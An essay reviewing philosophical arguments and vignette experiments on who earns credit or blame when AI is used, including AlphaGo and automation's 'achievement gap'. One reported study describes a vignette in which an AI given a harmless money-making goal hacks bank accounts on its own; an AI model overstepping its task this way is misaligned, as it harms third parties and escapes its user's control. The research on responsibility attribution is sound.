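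AI may also make ordinary care harder. Watching a system that is nearly always right is dull, and staying alert can take more effort than reading the scans oneself. On Maslen and colleagues' account, that extra effort increases the praise the person checking deserves, provided that the checking is worth doing. Danaher and Nyholm point out that nobody can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and checking a system that never erred would have almost no value. Diligent checking therefore earns credit, and careless checking blame, only where there are errors that a person could catch. This is a good reason to think of diligence and negligence as counterparts.

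Nyholm could answer that a diligent user earns credit for checking, while nobody earns credit for the result. An editor who corrects every mistake in a novel deserves thanks for the editing, but she has not written the novel. That seems right for a poem or an essay, but less so for a medical report, because a report is valuable mainly for being correct, and the person who checks it helps make it correct.

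### Wolf and Nelkin's opposite asymmetry

Some philosophers hold that blame has stricter conditions than credit. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical Freedom*, argued that people must have been able to act differently to deserve blame, but not to deserve praise. Allen, in *Freedom and Reason*, recounts her example of a man who has learned to value generosity for its own sake and now cannot help being generous. Nobody thinks less of him for that, just as people mean it as a compliment when they say someone couldn't hurt a fly. If he were generous only to please his mother, he would deserve less praise, because he would be acting for the wrong reason.

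In *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, Russell (2024) discusses Wolf's later work, which developed the view. One of her characters, JoJo, the son of a cruel dictator, grows up absorbing his father's values so thoroughly that he cannot see what is wrong with them. Wolf holds that he is not responsible for his cruelty. Another, a professor called Rose, watches television when she ought to be grading papers. She is to blame, because she can see what she ought to do and nothing prevents her from doing it.

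Wolf thinks that credit and blame both require the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so is already using this ability, so it doesn't matter whether she could have acted badly. But someone who acts badly has the ability only if she could have acted well.

The philosopher Dana Nelkin defends a similar view with two arguments, the first of which is about fairness. Blame can bring penalties, so it seems fair that a person should have had a chance to avoid it, but nobody complains of having had no chance to avoid a reward. According to Rosell (2014), in the review *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin*, Nelkin herself questions this argument, because deciding that someone is blameworthy doesn't settle whether to penalise her.

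Her second argument, which Moya also uses, relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do:

1. A person is to blame for an act only if she ought not to have done it.
2. She ought not to have done it only if she was able not to do it.
3. So she is to blame only if she was able not to do it.

A parallel argument for praise would start from the premise that a person deserves praise only if she ought to have done what she did. This would imply only that she was able to do it, not that she could have done anything else. The premise is doubtful for acts that go beyond duty, but dropping it would not show that praise requires the ability to do otherwise.

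Critics have attacked both parts of the view. Garrett (2013), in another review, *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, objects that failing to derive a requirement for praise doesn't show that none exists. Rosell asks why praise can fairly depend on things outside a person's control if blame can't, since an undeserved A is as unfair as an undeserved F.

Moya discusses a possible counterexample to the claim that people are to blame only if they could have done otherwise, modelled on the cases of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A student called Ann lies to a classmate about the date of an exam. She doesn't know that a neurosurgeon has put a device in her brain that would have made her lie if she had been about to decide against it. The device never operates, and Ann seems to be to blame even though she could not have avoided lying. Moya still defends the asymmetry, which remains a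 minority view.

Wolf and Nelkin's asymmetry is the reverse of Nyholm's. They hold that someone who could not have done otherwise can deserve credit but not blame, while Nyholm holds that someone who put in no effort, talent or sacrifice can deserve blame but not credit. Both views can be right, because Wolf and Nelkin are concerned with the options a person had and Nyholm with what she contributed. A firefighter who could not bring herself to stand by while people burned deserves credit on both views, since she risked her life for them. The person who printed unchecked drug doses deserves blame on both, since she could have checked them.

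Moya borrows a comparison from Wolf between a rescuer who jumps into the water at once and another who first considers the damage to her clothes. The first seems more praiseworthy, although she had less inner resistance to overcome. This would be a problem for Nyholm if effort alone earned credit. On Maslen and colleagues' account it isn't, because both rescuers take the same risk and the first shows the stronger commitment.

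Anyone who accepts both asymmetries will have to excuse some users whom Nyholm's argument might seem to condemn. A radiologist whose hospital allows her forty seconds a scan may be unable to examine it properly, and Wolf and Nelkin would not blame her for failing to do what she could not. Nyholm could reply that the radiologist could have told the hospital earlier that the schedule was unsafe. If she did and the hospital kept the schedule, its managers were the ones who could have done otherwise.

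## Do people in fact credit and blame this way?

Most experiments on credit and blame use vignettes, short stories in which someone causes a good or bad outcome. Researchers change one detail, such as whether the character used AI, show each version to different people and compare the ratings. They often report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

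If people judge as Nyholm recommends, using AI should lower a character's credit but not her blame. The designer–deployer thesis predicts little credit for designers and much blame for deployers.

### Praise and blame without AI

People judge good and bad outcomes differently even in stories without machines. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) told 78 people in a New York park about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. He knows it will also affect the environment and says he doesn't care. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. People also thought he deserved blame for the harm but little praise for the benefit. The chairman has the same attitude in both versions, so the result is close to Nyholm's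 pattern.

Other research suggests that praise is in some ways easier to give than blame. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, review studies in which people paid more attention to intentions and other mental states when judging bad acts than good ones. *Which Matters More*, a 2025 study of moral praise and blame, suggests that people want good reasons before they blame anyone because a false accusation can ruin a relationship or provoke retaliation, whereas undeserved praise seems to harm nobody. People might therefore praise a dog or a robot that they would hesitate to blame.

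Washington and Friedman tested this in three experiments with 746 US residents. In one story, Ari wanders away from Kenny in a park and meets a boy who has dropped his teddy bear in a pond. Ari either gives the bear back or runs off with it. Depending on the version, Ari is Kenny's pet, robot, child or employee. Participants rated who deserved more praise or blame on a seven-point scale from "definitely Ari" to "definitely Kenny". When Ari was a robot, ratings were 1.47 points closer to Kenny for the theft than for the good deed.

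In a second experiment, people rated the robot and its owner separately. This time the robot attacked a man who had entered its owner's back garden, and the man was either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. People gave the owner about one point more blame than the robot, but 0.7 points less praise.

This gives Nyholm's thesis less support than it seems to. People praised the robot significantly more than they blamed it, by 2.17 points, but their ratings of praise and blame for the owner did not differ significantly. Owners therefore fared badly only in comparison with their robots. The pattern also disappeared for employees, who received both more praise and more blame than their employers. Washington and Friedman suggest that people might come to see very sophisticated robots in the same way.

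### Users of language models

The most direct test of Nyholm's thesis is the four-country experiment by Earp and colleagues, which had 1,802 participants (448 in the United Kingdom, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore). Each read about Robin, who skimmed a blog post and published it. Robin had either written the post by hand with information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model personalised on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out to be full of either useful information or disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

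When Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand, Robin received 18.5 fewer points of credit in the United Kingdom, 24.7 fewer in the United States and 11.8 fewer in China (*d* = 0.74, 0.96 and 0.59). Blame for the disinformation rose by 11.4 points in the United Kingdom (*d* = 0.67) but did not change significantly in the United States or China. A programming error invalidated the handwritten condition in Singapore, so there is no comparison for that country.

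Nyholm's thesis predicts this, and the British participants went further than it requires. They may have thought it careless to publish a chatbot's text after a quick look, though Robin also gave the handwritten post only a quick look.

The extra credit for using a personalised model was 14 to 18 points everywhere except China, where the difference was not significant. In the United Kingdom and the United States, it offset most of the credit Robin lost by using AI, and the remaining gap with writing by hand was not significant. Yet Robin put no more work into this post. People seem to have counted the effort that went into Robin's earlier writing, which Nyholm could accept, or they may have felt that the text was more Robin's own.

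Robin also got more blame than credit in every condition, including the handwritten one. That fits the view that credit was already harder to earn than blame before AI. Earp and colleagues warn, though, that they collected the two ratings on different scales, so 60 points of blame may not match 60 points of credit. Comparing credit with credit and blame with blame avoids this problem, and those comparisons favour Nyholm.

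The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of his thesis. First, the researchers preregistered their predictions about the two kinds of model, recording them before they collected data, but did not preregister the comparison with handwriting. Second, Robin is careless in every version, so the results show that using AI does not lead people to excuse a careless user, but not how people would judge a user who had checked every claim.

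### Drivers and teammates

When the AI is more like a partner than a writing tool, people do excuse users to some extent. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver whose car has an AI assistant that warns of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or narrowly avoided crashing. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility from −100 to 100.

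An active assistant reduced the driver's rated responsibility for avoiding a crash by 43 points (*d* = 0.95) and for having one by 28 points (*d* = 0.54). Drivers therefore lost more credit than blame, as Nyholm would expect, but lost a good deal of both. With the assistant active, the driver's rated responsibility for the two outcomes differed by only three points.

Ratings of the assistant differed far more. People held an active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash (*d* = 1.64), and rated it about as responsible as the driver for the good outcome. Longin suggested to PsyPost (2023) that people relax their standards when nobody is harmed, so they find it easier to credit a machine than to blame it. As with Washington and Friedman's robot owners, the machine received a large share of the credit but a smaller share of the blame.

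The size of this effect is uncertain because Longin and colleagues ran the crash and the avoided crash as separate stages with separate groups of people, who may have differed in other ways. But the AI label clearly mattered. In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers described the same crash with a warning system without AI, and whether that system was active made no significant difference to anyone's rating. In the main study, participants had treated the AI assistant as responsible even though they described it as a tool.

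Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem at first to have found the opposite. In four studies, about 1,800 participants in total considered a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, where it was unclear which member caused the mistake. People held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI rather than a second human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (*d* = 0.24 to 0.71). They did this even when they had to imagine being the human member, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less autonomous, which helped to explain the result.

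The two findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had AI help with a driver who had none, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Perhaps any partner takes some of the blame, but an AI takes less than a person would. If so, a loan officer whose bank replaces her colleague with an AI system will face more blame for the team's mistakes than before. Nyilasy and colleagues did not ask who deserves credit when such a team does well, so their studies support only the blame half of Nyholm's thesis.

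### Blaming the machine itself

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found another way machines escape blame. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Many people fall ill if the season is dry, but if it is rainy the fertiliser washes away harmlessly.

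How much people blamed the robot, Jarvis, depended most on whether it knew. But they blamed it less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. People usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible and so blame the robot less.

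If that is right, the effect helps to explain why users and deployers get blamed for what machines do, but the evidence for it is thin. The drop in blame was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047), and not significant when it didn't. The researchers also asked only about Jarvis, so they could not tell whether the blame went to anyone else. And being lucky enough to pollute without hurting anyone is different from doing something that deserves credit.

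Other experiments suggest that people mostly blame whoever did wrong, human or machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants about driving, medicine and military decisions. A human and a machine acted independently, and participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied a case in which a user gives an AI system a harmless goal, making money, and it hacks bank accounts to do so. The 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45, and they also saw the AI as much more of a cause. In a second study of about 160 people, those who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

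People blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same choice, though. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack the accounts, the person got 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI in the original roles.

Participants gave 45 points of blame to a user who made an innocent request, which is hard to reconcile with Nyholm's premises, under which people deserve blame only for recklessness, negligence or something worse. Participants may have thought it careless to give a capable system such an open-ended instruction. Or they may have blamed the user merely for starting the chain of events, in which case people blame users of AI more readily than Nyholm thinks they should.

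People may judge everyday decisions differently. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about good and bad outcomes of decisions that a human and an AI had made together. According to Carro and Lagnado, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible than the human. This is hard to reconcile with the bank studies unless people expect an employee with a duty to applicants to supervise the AI more closely than someone making an ordinary choice would.

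### Designers and deployers

Experiments on how people judge AI designers nearly always measure blame. The main exception is *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), and no later experiment seems to have measured credit to designers. The paper was inspired by *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the art collective Obvious made with AI and Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. Robbie Barrat, a teenager whose code Obvious had apparently adapted, got none of the money.

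Participants read about an AI-generated picture that either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for copyright infringement. They judged the AI, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, the artist who trained it, the curator who chose the picture and the crowd whose work supplied the training material. The technologist is the clearest example of a designer. The artist and the curator are closer to users, although training the system is partly a designer's job.

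In the second of two studies by Epstein and colleagues, some of the roughly 320 participants read about AI as a tool in an artist's hands, and others read about an AI artist that acted by itself. Those who read about an AI artist held the human artist less responsible and the technologist more responsible. Both effects had a *d* a little under 0.4, calculated from the published statistics. These participants also assigned the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger share when dividing $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the description depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

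When the AI was described as an agent, participants gave the artist less credit and the technologist more. This is some evidence against the view that talking about what "the model" does makes people forget its engineers. Participants still ranked the technologist third, behind the artist and the curator and ahead of only the crowd. They thought that someone in Barrat's position should get some credit, but less than the people who used his code.

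In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) report three studies, with 1,153 participants in all, on who is to blame when an AI system rejects a job applicant or misjudges an emergency patient. Their "user" is the deployer, the company or hospital that installs the system. In the hospital stories, the system classifies a patient with worrying symptoms as non-critical. It gives no reason, a medical reason, or a discriminatory one, such as that the patient is a woman. After eight hours, the patient either sees a doctor and gets medication or dies without proper care.

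People blamed the hospital and the developer for different things. The patient's death affected blame for the hospital most, accounting for 7% to 8% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, against 2% to 3% for the developer. A discriminatory reason affected blame for the developer more, accounting for 6% to 7%, against 1% to 2% for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers shape how a system decides and deployers choose where to use it.

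These results give some support to the idea that people blame the deployer when a system fails. Participants blamed the hospital noticeably more if the patient died, even though it used the same system in the same way in both versions. But they also blamed developers heavily, and those who blamed the AI did not blame its developer any less. The studies included no cases where the system succeeded, so they can't show whether people forget developers when a system works.

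Carro and Lagnado found that blame can move from users to designers. In one version of the hacking story, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. In another, it had run the tests, learned that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both versions, and gave it 78 points of blame in the second. Mentioning the developer lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. But the developer was clearly at fault in both versions, so people might be more lenient towards one that had tested its system properly.

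The strongest evidence that blame lands on the wrong party comes from mock jurors. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans two stories each about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company offering it. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

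About 36% of participants had given the AI some fault in at least one story. If the company should take over all the AI's fault, it took on too little in 73% of the cases where participants had given the AI some. The remaining fault went to the user, the victim or both.

That is a demanding standard, because a juror who scales up everyone's share in proportion will fail it. One juror first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Once the AI dropped out, scaling up the other three shares would have given roughly 12%, 47% and 41%, with no change in their relative fault. The juror instead gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company ended with less fault than it had before. When proportional scaling is used as the baseline, fault moved away from the company in 27% of cases.

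The 27% is the better guide to how often people shift fault unfairly, since the larger figure rests on the assumption that the company should answer for everything its system does. Even so, a substantial minority of those who blamed the AI moved some of that blame to users and victims when they could have given it to the company.

How human an AI seems may also affect how much blame its makers receive. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports a study in which people read about wrongs such as racist automatic photo tagging. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind tended to blame it more and, when they had to distribute blame, to give less to the company behind it. This conflicts with the art study, in which people assigned the technologist more responsibility when the AI seemed more human-like. The results may differ because people see a lone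 programmer as the creator of an artificial artist, but see a company as another party that can share blame with its product. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The main experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Participants | Who people judged | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe | 78 | Company chairman, no AI | Good and bad | Blame for a harmful side effect, little praise for a helpful one |
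| Washington and Friedman | 746 | Robots, pets and others, with their owners or superiors | Good and bad | Robot owners got more blame than the robot but less praise |
| Earp and colleagues | 1,802 | User of a language model | Good and bad | A standard model lowered credit; blame stayed level or rose |
| Longin and colleagues | 746, then 194 | Driver and AI assistant | Good and bad | Driver lost more credit than blame; AI got more credit than blame |
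| Nyilasy and colleagues | About 1,800 | Human member of a team | Bad | More responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one |
| Stuart and Kneer | 513 | Employee, company or robot | Harm or lucky escape | Robot got less blame when harm followed |
| Meier and colleagues | 628 | Human and machine | Bad | Blame followed wrongdoing, whether human or machine |
| Carro and Lagnado | 50 to about 160 per study | User, AI and developer | Bad | AI got more blame if it chose the harmful means; adding a developer helped the user |
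| Brailsford and colleagues | 321 | Human and AI | Good and bad | AI tended to get more responsibility |
| Epstein and colleagues | About 320 in the second study | AI, technologist, artist, curator and crowd | Good and bad | Describing the AI as an agent helped the technologist's credit and hurt the artist's |
| Lima and colleagues | 1,153 | AI, developer and deployer | Bad | Unfairness mainly raised the developer's blame, and harm the deployer's |
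| Nguyen and colleagues | 199 | Victim, user, AI and company | Bad | Some of the AI's fault moved to users and victims |

### The limits of vignettes

Nearly all these studies name the parties and then ask about each one. They are a poor test of whether people overlook designers when a system succeeds, because respondents can't overlook designers whom the questionnaire mentions. A better test would describe a successful system and ask an open question about who deserves credit.

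How much people blame a user can also depend on how many parties the story includes. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the hacking AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked it to make money fell from 50 points to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Real AI systems have many components and contributors, so a user's share of the blame may depend a good deal on how many of them a journalist or lawyer describes.

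The studies also measured different things. Earp and colleagues asked about credit and blame, Longin and colleagues mainly about responsibility, and Epstein and colleagues about responsibility and money. Someone can be responsible for avoiding a crash without deserving much praise for it, so the drivers' 43 points are not strictly comparable with Robin's lost credit. Most participants were British or American, and when Earp and colleagues included other countries, the Chinese results differed from the rest.

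People who read a vignette have nothing at stake, so they lack the incentives that Nyholm describes. *Don't blame me* (2026) came a little closer to real work. Its 274 participants supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Narrowing their choices did not change how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was. If participants had wanted to shift blame, they could easily have blamed a system that left them only one option, but their jobs did not depend on the drone, so they too lacked a strong incentive to do so.

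None of the experiments varied how carefully a user checked an AI's work and then measured both credit and blame. That comparison matters most for Nyholm's thesis because it would show whether people would give Robin nearly full credit for a generated post if Robin had spent an evening checking it.

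## Who achieves something when the machine succeeds?

Robin at least skimmed the blog post before publishing it, and the radiologist signs her reports, but some AI systems succeed without anyone choosing or checking the individual results. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, and no human picked its moves. When Lee, who had won 18 world titles, retired in 2019, he told reporters that even becoming the number one player would no longer put him at the top.

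Nyholm asks who won that match. According to Big Think, he considers the system itself, the DeepMind employee who placed its stones on the board, and the engineers, who played none of the games. He also considers the possibility that nobody won.

### Four variables

Danaher and Nyholm's paper on the achievement gap offers a way to compare these candidates. They treat achievement as the positive side of responsibility, so whether someone has achieved something depends partly on whether she deserves praise for it. Their account combines Maslen and colleagues' work on praise with that of the philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose book *Achievement* came out in 2015. It has four variables:

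1. The value of the output. A more valuable result makes for a greater achievement, although a neutral one, such as a title at Go, can still count.
2. The person's causal contribution. She must play a significant part in producing the result, and not by luck. A lottery winner bought the winning ticket but didn't achieve her fortune. Bill Gates was lucky too, but he also wrote software and ran a company.
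3. The cost of her commitment, in time, effort, attention or stress.
4. Whether she acted voluntarily. A billionaire who gives away his money at gunpoint deserves less credit than one who chooses to.

Danaher and Nyholm ask for an overall judgement without assigning weights to the variables. For instance, someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something by finishing it.

Bradford's own account has fewer conditions. She requires that the task be difficult and that the person cause the result competently, but not that the result be valuable, as Scripter explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024). Competence takes some understanding, and Epoché Magazine quotes her as saying that achievers need "the right sort of understanding about the final product". This rules out a student who circles the correct answer by accident.

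### The man who placed the stones

The employee at the board for AlphaGo was Aja Huang, and a photo caption in Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) identifies him as DeepMind's lead programmer. He was also a strong player, ranked 6-dan, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Shih-Chieh Huang*. He had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go, and his earlier program Erica had won a gold medal at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Big Think's account wrongly describes him as someone who did not understand AlphaGo's strategies, did not need to be a skilled player and perhaps did not fully grasp the rules.

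Nyholm can easily repair the example. Huang earned no credit by placing the stones, because anyone able to copy a move from a screen could have done it. But the mistake is relevant to the worry that people overlook designers when their systems succeed. Huang helped build AlphaGo and sat at the board in front of the cameras, yet a later retelling treated him as someone who only placed the stones.

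The candidates compare as follows, with Lee added for the one game he won.

| Candidate | Value of the output | Causal contribution | Cost of commitment | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Neutral as a game, high as a technical advance | Large for the program, small for any single move | Years of work | Yes |
| AlphaGo | Neutral as a game | Direct, and not lucky | None that it could feel or give up | It had no choice to make |
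| Huang, as stone-placer | Neutral as a game | Necessary, but easy to replace | A few hours | Yes |
| Lee, in the game he won | Neutral as a game | Direct, and not lucky | A career of study | Yes |

### Is building the player the achievement?

Danaher and Nyholm deny that AlphaGo's programmers were meaningfully responsible for its specific winning moves. The program learned by extrapolating from earlier games and came up with tactics that surprised both its creators and professional players. They add that the engineers had a lighter task than someone who had to work out the best strategies and code them.

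Their point about effort is weak, as their own marathon example shows. They say that an amateur may struggle more during the race than a professional without achieving more, because the professional has already given up years to training. The engineers had likewise done their work before the match began. They had to discover how to make a program that could play Go at that level, which nobody had done before, even though they didn't have to discover how to play that well themselves.

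The point about causing the moves is better, and a test from von Kriegstein (2018) helps to show its scope. He proposes that someone reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts as she does for that reason. DeepMind's engineers wanted to beat a champion, and they trained AlphaGo as they did because it made winning more likely. None of them aimed to play a particular move on a particular turn, so they meet von Kriegstein's condition for winning the match but not for playing the individual moves.

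Von Kriegstein's condition is only a necessary one, so meeting it does not prove that the victory was their achievement. Bradford's requirement of understanding might still exclude them, because they knew how the training worked and could measure how strong the program had become, but could not always explain why it preferred one move to another. Demanding that explanation seems too strict, though. A plant breeder who spends ten years producing a disease-resistant wheat has achieved something, even if she does not know which genes are responsible.

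The philosopher Michael Sandel has said that when athletes use steroids, admiration shifts from the player to his pharmacist. If he is right, some of the credit that leaves the users of AI may pass to its designers, but not all of it does. The pharmacist deserves admiration for the drug, not for the timing of the swing. Similarly, the engineers deserve credit for a program that could beat Lee, but not for the inventiveness that commentators admired in its play. If a human player had found those moves, that inventiveness would have been hers. So the best answer to Nyholm's question is that the engineers achieved the victory and nobody achieved the individual moves.

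The same reasoning applies to the game AlphaGo lost. The engineers did not choose the losing moves or the winning ones. Nobody had reason to blame them, since losing a game of Go hurts no one and they had not been careless.

### Could the achievement be AlphaGo's own?

People often talk as though the machine itself had achieved something. The Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, awarded AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan, the highest rank. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's log of the match, credits the program with "creative moves" in the second game. For one of those moves, AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, as saying that the program "really discovered this for itself".

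Kieval defends this way of talking in *Artificial achievements* (2023). Machine learning systems often succeed using new and insightful methods that their designers can't decipher. Kieval argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account and is directly attributable to the system.

Difficulty is the hardest feature to establish. Beating Lee is very difficult for a person, but it isn't obvious what would make it difficult for a program. Maslen and colleagues understand effort as overcoming something unpleasant, and AlphaGo presumably found nothing unpleasant. If a large amount of computation is enough, then a computer that forecasts the weather also achieves something. Danaher and Nyholm's account excludes AlphaGo more firmly, because it makes achievement depend on what the achiever gave up and whether she acted voluntarily.

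Kieval also points out that an achievement by a machine might have no value at all on Bradford's account, which explains the value of achievements by the distinctively human capacities that people exercise in them. Machine achievements would be less awkward for Nyholm. The positive responsibility gap would remain even if he granted that AlphaGo achieved something. He could still say that nobody deserves credit for it, because credit reflects well on whoever receives it, and a program has no character or reputation to improve.

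### Supervisors, mechanics and order-followers

Nyholm is more concerned with jobs than with Go. He suggests to Big Think that more and more people may end up like his imagined stone-placer, carrying out tasks while the intelligence comes from elsewhere. Danaher and Nyholm's paper gives the detailed argument. If a machine replaces a worker entirely, she no longer achieves anything in that job. More often, the machine takes over some of her tasks and she works alongside it, supervising it, maintaining it or following its instructions.

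Supervisors lose the least achievement to automation because they can still do the creative work, as engineers do when they design a car and leave the assembly to robots. Danaher and Nyholm worry that few people will get such jobs, and that a system which learns for itself cuts even supervisors off from the results. Their example is AlphaGo's programmers, who are unlike ordinary supervisors because they chose the goal and built the program that reached it. The radiologist did neither, so when the scan reader finds a tumour, her claim to the achievement must rest on her own checking and decisions.

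Danaher and Nyholm compare mechanics to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform it. The comparison understates what some mechanics achieve. A technician who gets a failed ventilator working again has done something valuable and difficult, and her part in it is clear. But a mechanic who spends most of her week waiting for a fault has fewer chances to achieve anything than the skilled workers the machine replaced.

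People who follow a machine's instructions seem to lose the most. In one of Danaher and Nyholm's examples, an algorithm studies existing designs to work out how to build a more efficient car, and people then assemble it. In another, an Amazon warehouse worker collects goods along a route an algorithm has planned, and doesn't dare leave it in case she is slower. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation makes such people's own tasks less valuable, reduces what they sacrifice by committing to the result, and weakens the causal link between them and the product. They give little weight to whether the work is voluntary, because people can achieve things they didn't freely choose to do.

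### Tigard's objection

In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard accepted that automation threatens achievement at work but denied that this creates a responsibility gap. He started from the philosopher David Shoemaker's formula, in which a responsible person is worthy of some response, for some act or attitude, because of some capacity she has. Praise and blame are the responses in this formula, and an achievement is one of the things people respond to, like a kindness or a lie. Tigard therefore concluded that an "achievement gap" is no more a gap in responsibility than a shortage of kindness would be.

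That is partly a complaint about the name, and Tigard also considers a more charitable version, on which there is a gap when praise for a success seems fitting but nobody is a fitting person to praise. He thinks these two conditions never hold together. Suppose he receives birthday wishes from a long-lost friend and feels grateful, then learns that her digital calendar sent the message automatically. Once he knows there is nobody to thank, thanks no longer seem fitting, and the gap disappears.

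But this argument may also rule out negative gaps. Someone who learns that every human involved in a fatal accident had a good excuse may also stop thinking that blame is fitting. If that is enough to close the gap, there are no responsibility gaps of either kind, which is more than Tigard sets out to show in his reply. Himmelreich avoids this problem by asking whether a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Under that test, there can be gaps in both blame and credit.

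Tigard has a better point about who gets hurt. When nobody is to blame, the victim suffers because she wanted an apology or compensation, whereas when nobody deserves praise, a person who wanted to give it is mildly disappointed at most. Danaher and Nyholm worry about the workers instead, and Tigard replies that workers who deserve no praise are not harmed by not getting it. But they can lose the chance to deserve it. A footballer who spends the season on the bench has no right to a medal, but she has lost the chance to earn one, and that matters to her.

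The two gaps have the same structure but harm different people. An injured patient has a claim against somebody, at least for an explanation, while a worker left with less to be proud of may have no claim against anyone. This helps to explain why the law offers a worker much more when a machine injures her than when it takes the interesting part of her job.

### Scripter on gains and losses

Scripter sets Tigard's dispute aside, because workers may have fewer chances to achieve things whatever philosophers call the problem. He asks instead how much Danaher and Nyholm have shown. Their thesis could mean that automation removes some opportunities for achievement at work (the weak reading) or that it leaves people with fewer opportunities overall (the strong reading). He accepts the weak thesis but finds that the argument for the strong one is missing the premise that automation destroys more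 opportunities than it creates.

He describes two ways of creating them. In "achievement spread", a machine takes over one step of a larger job, so less skilled people get better results from the whole job. His example is a diagnostic app, like those the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes in China, which might let a doctor in rural West Virginia recognise cancers as reliably as a specialist in Boston. The specialist loses her advantage and diagnostic skill matters less, but more patients recover, which is the purpose of diagnosis.

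Scripter considers the objection that this only makes medicine easier. He imagines a company that gives ordinary people the power to cure any disease by touch, and grants that such cures would hardly be achievements. He replies that real doctors would still have plenty of difficult work, such as surgery and deciding on treatment.

The reply doesn't quite succeed. Surgery was just as difficult before the app, so its difficulty can't explain why the rural doctor now achieves more. The app has helped her patients and raised the value of what she produces, but it has also reduced her part in the diagnosis. Whether her achievement has grown depends on how much each variable counts, which Danaher and Nyholm do not specify.

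"Achievement swaps", in which the machine frees people's time for other work worth being proud of, are more convincing. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over the laborious calculations of 30 or 40 years ago and left his profession more time for designing models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable. When cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, the tellers could spend more time advising customers. People do the new work themselves, so nobody has to ask whether the machine deserves the credit.

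Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and Scripter doesn't claim to know the answer. Swaps also depend on employers, who can decide whether the time machines save leads to better work, more of the same work or no work. Scripter notes the philosopher Brett Karlan's warning that the losses may fall especially on already disadvantaged people.

Scripter argues that the warehouse is a poor example of an achievement gap. Choosing a path between the shelves was never much of an achievement, and following a scanner at speed for a whole shift is still physically hard. Bradford's account doesn't require an achievement to have a valuable product, so a very fast worker may even achieve something. But workers have lost control over their work. They go where the scanner directs them, and managers can use it to track their productivity from moment to moment. One worker told a researcher that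 eight hours could feel like 24. Scripter calls this loss of control an "autonomy gap". A manager who mistook it for a lack of achievement might offer prizes for the fastest worker and leave the surveillance in place.

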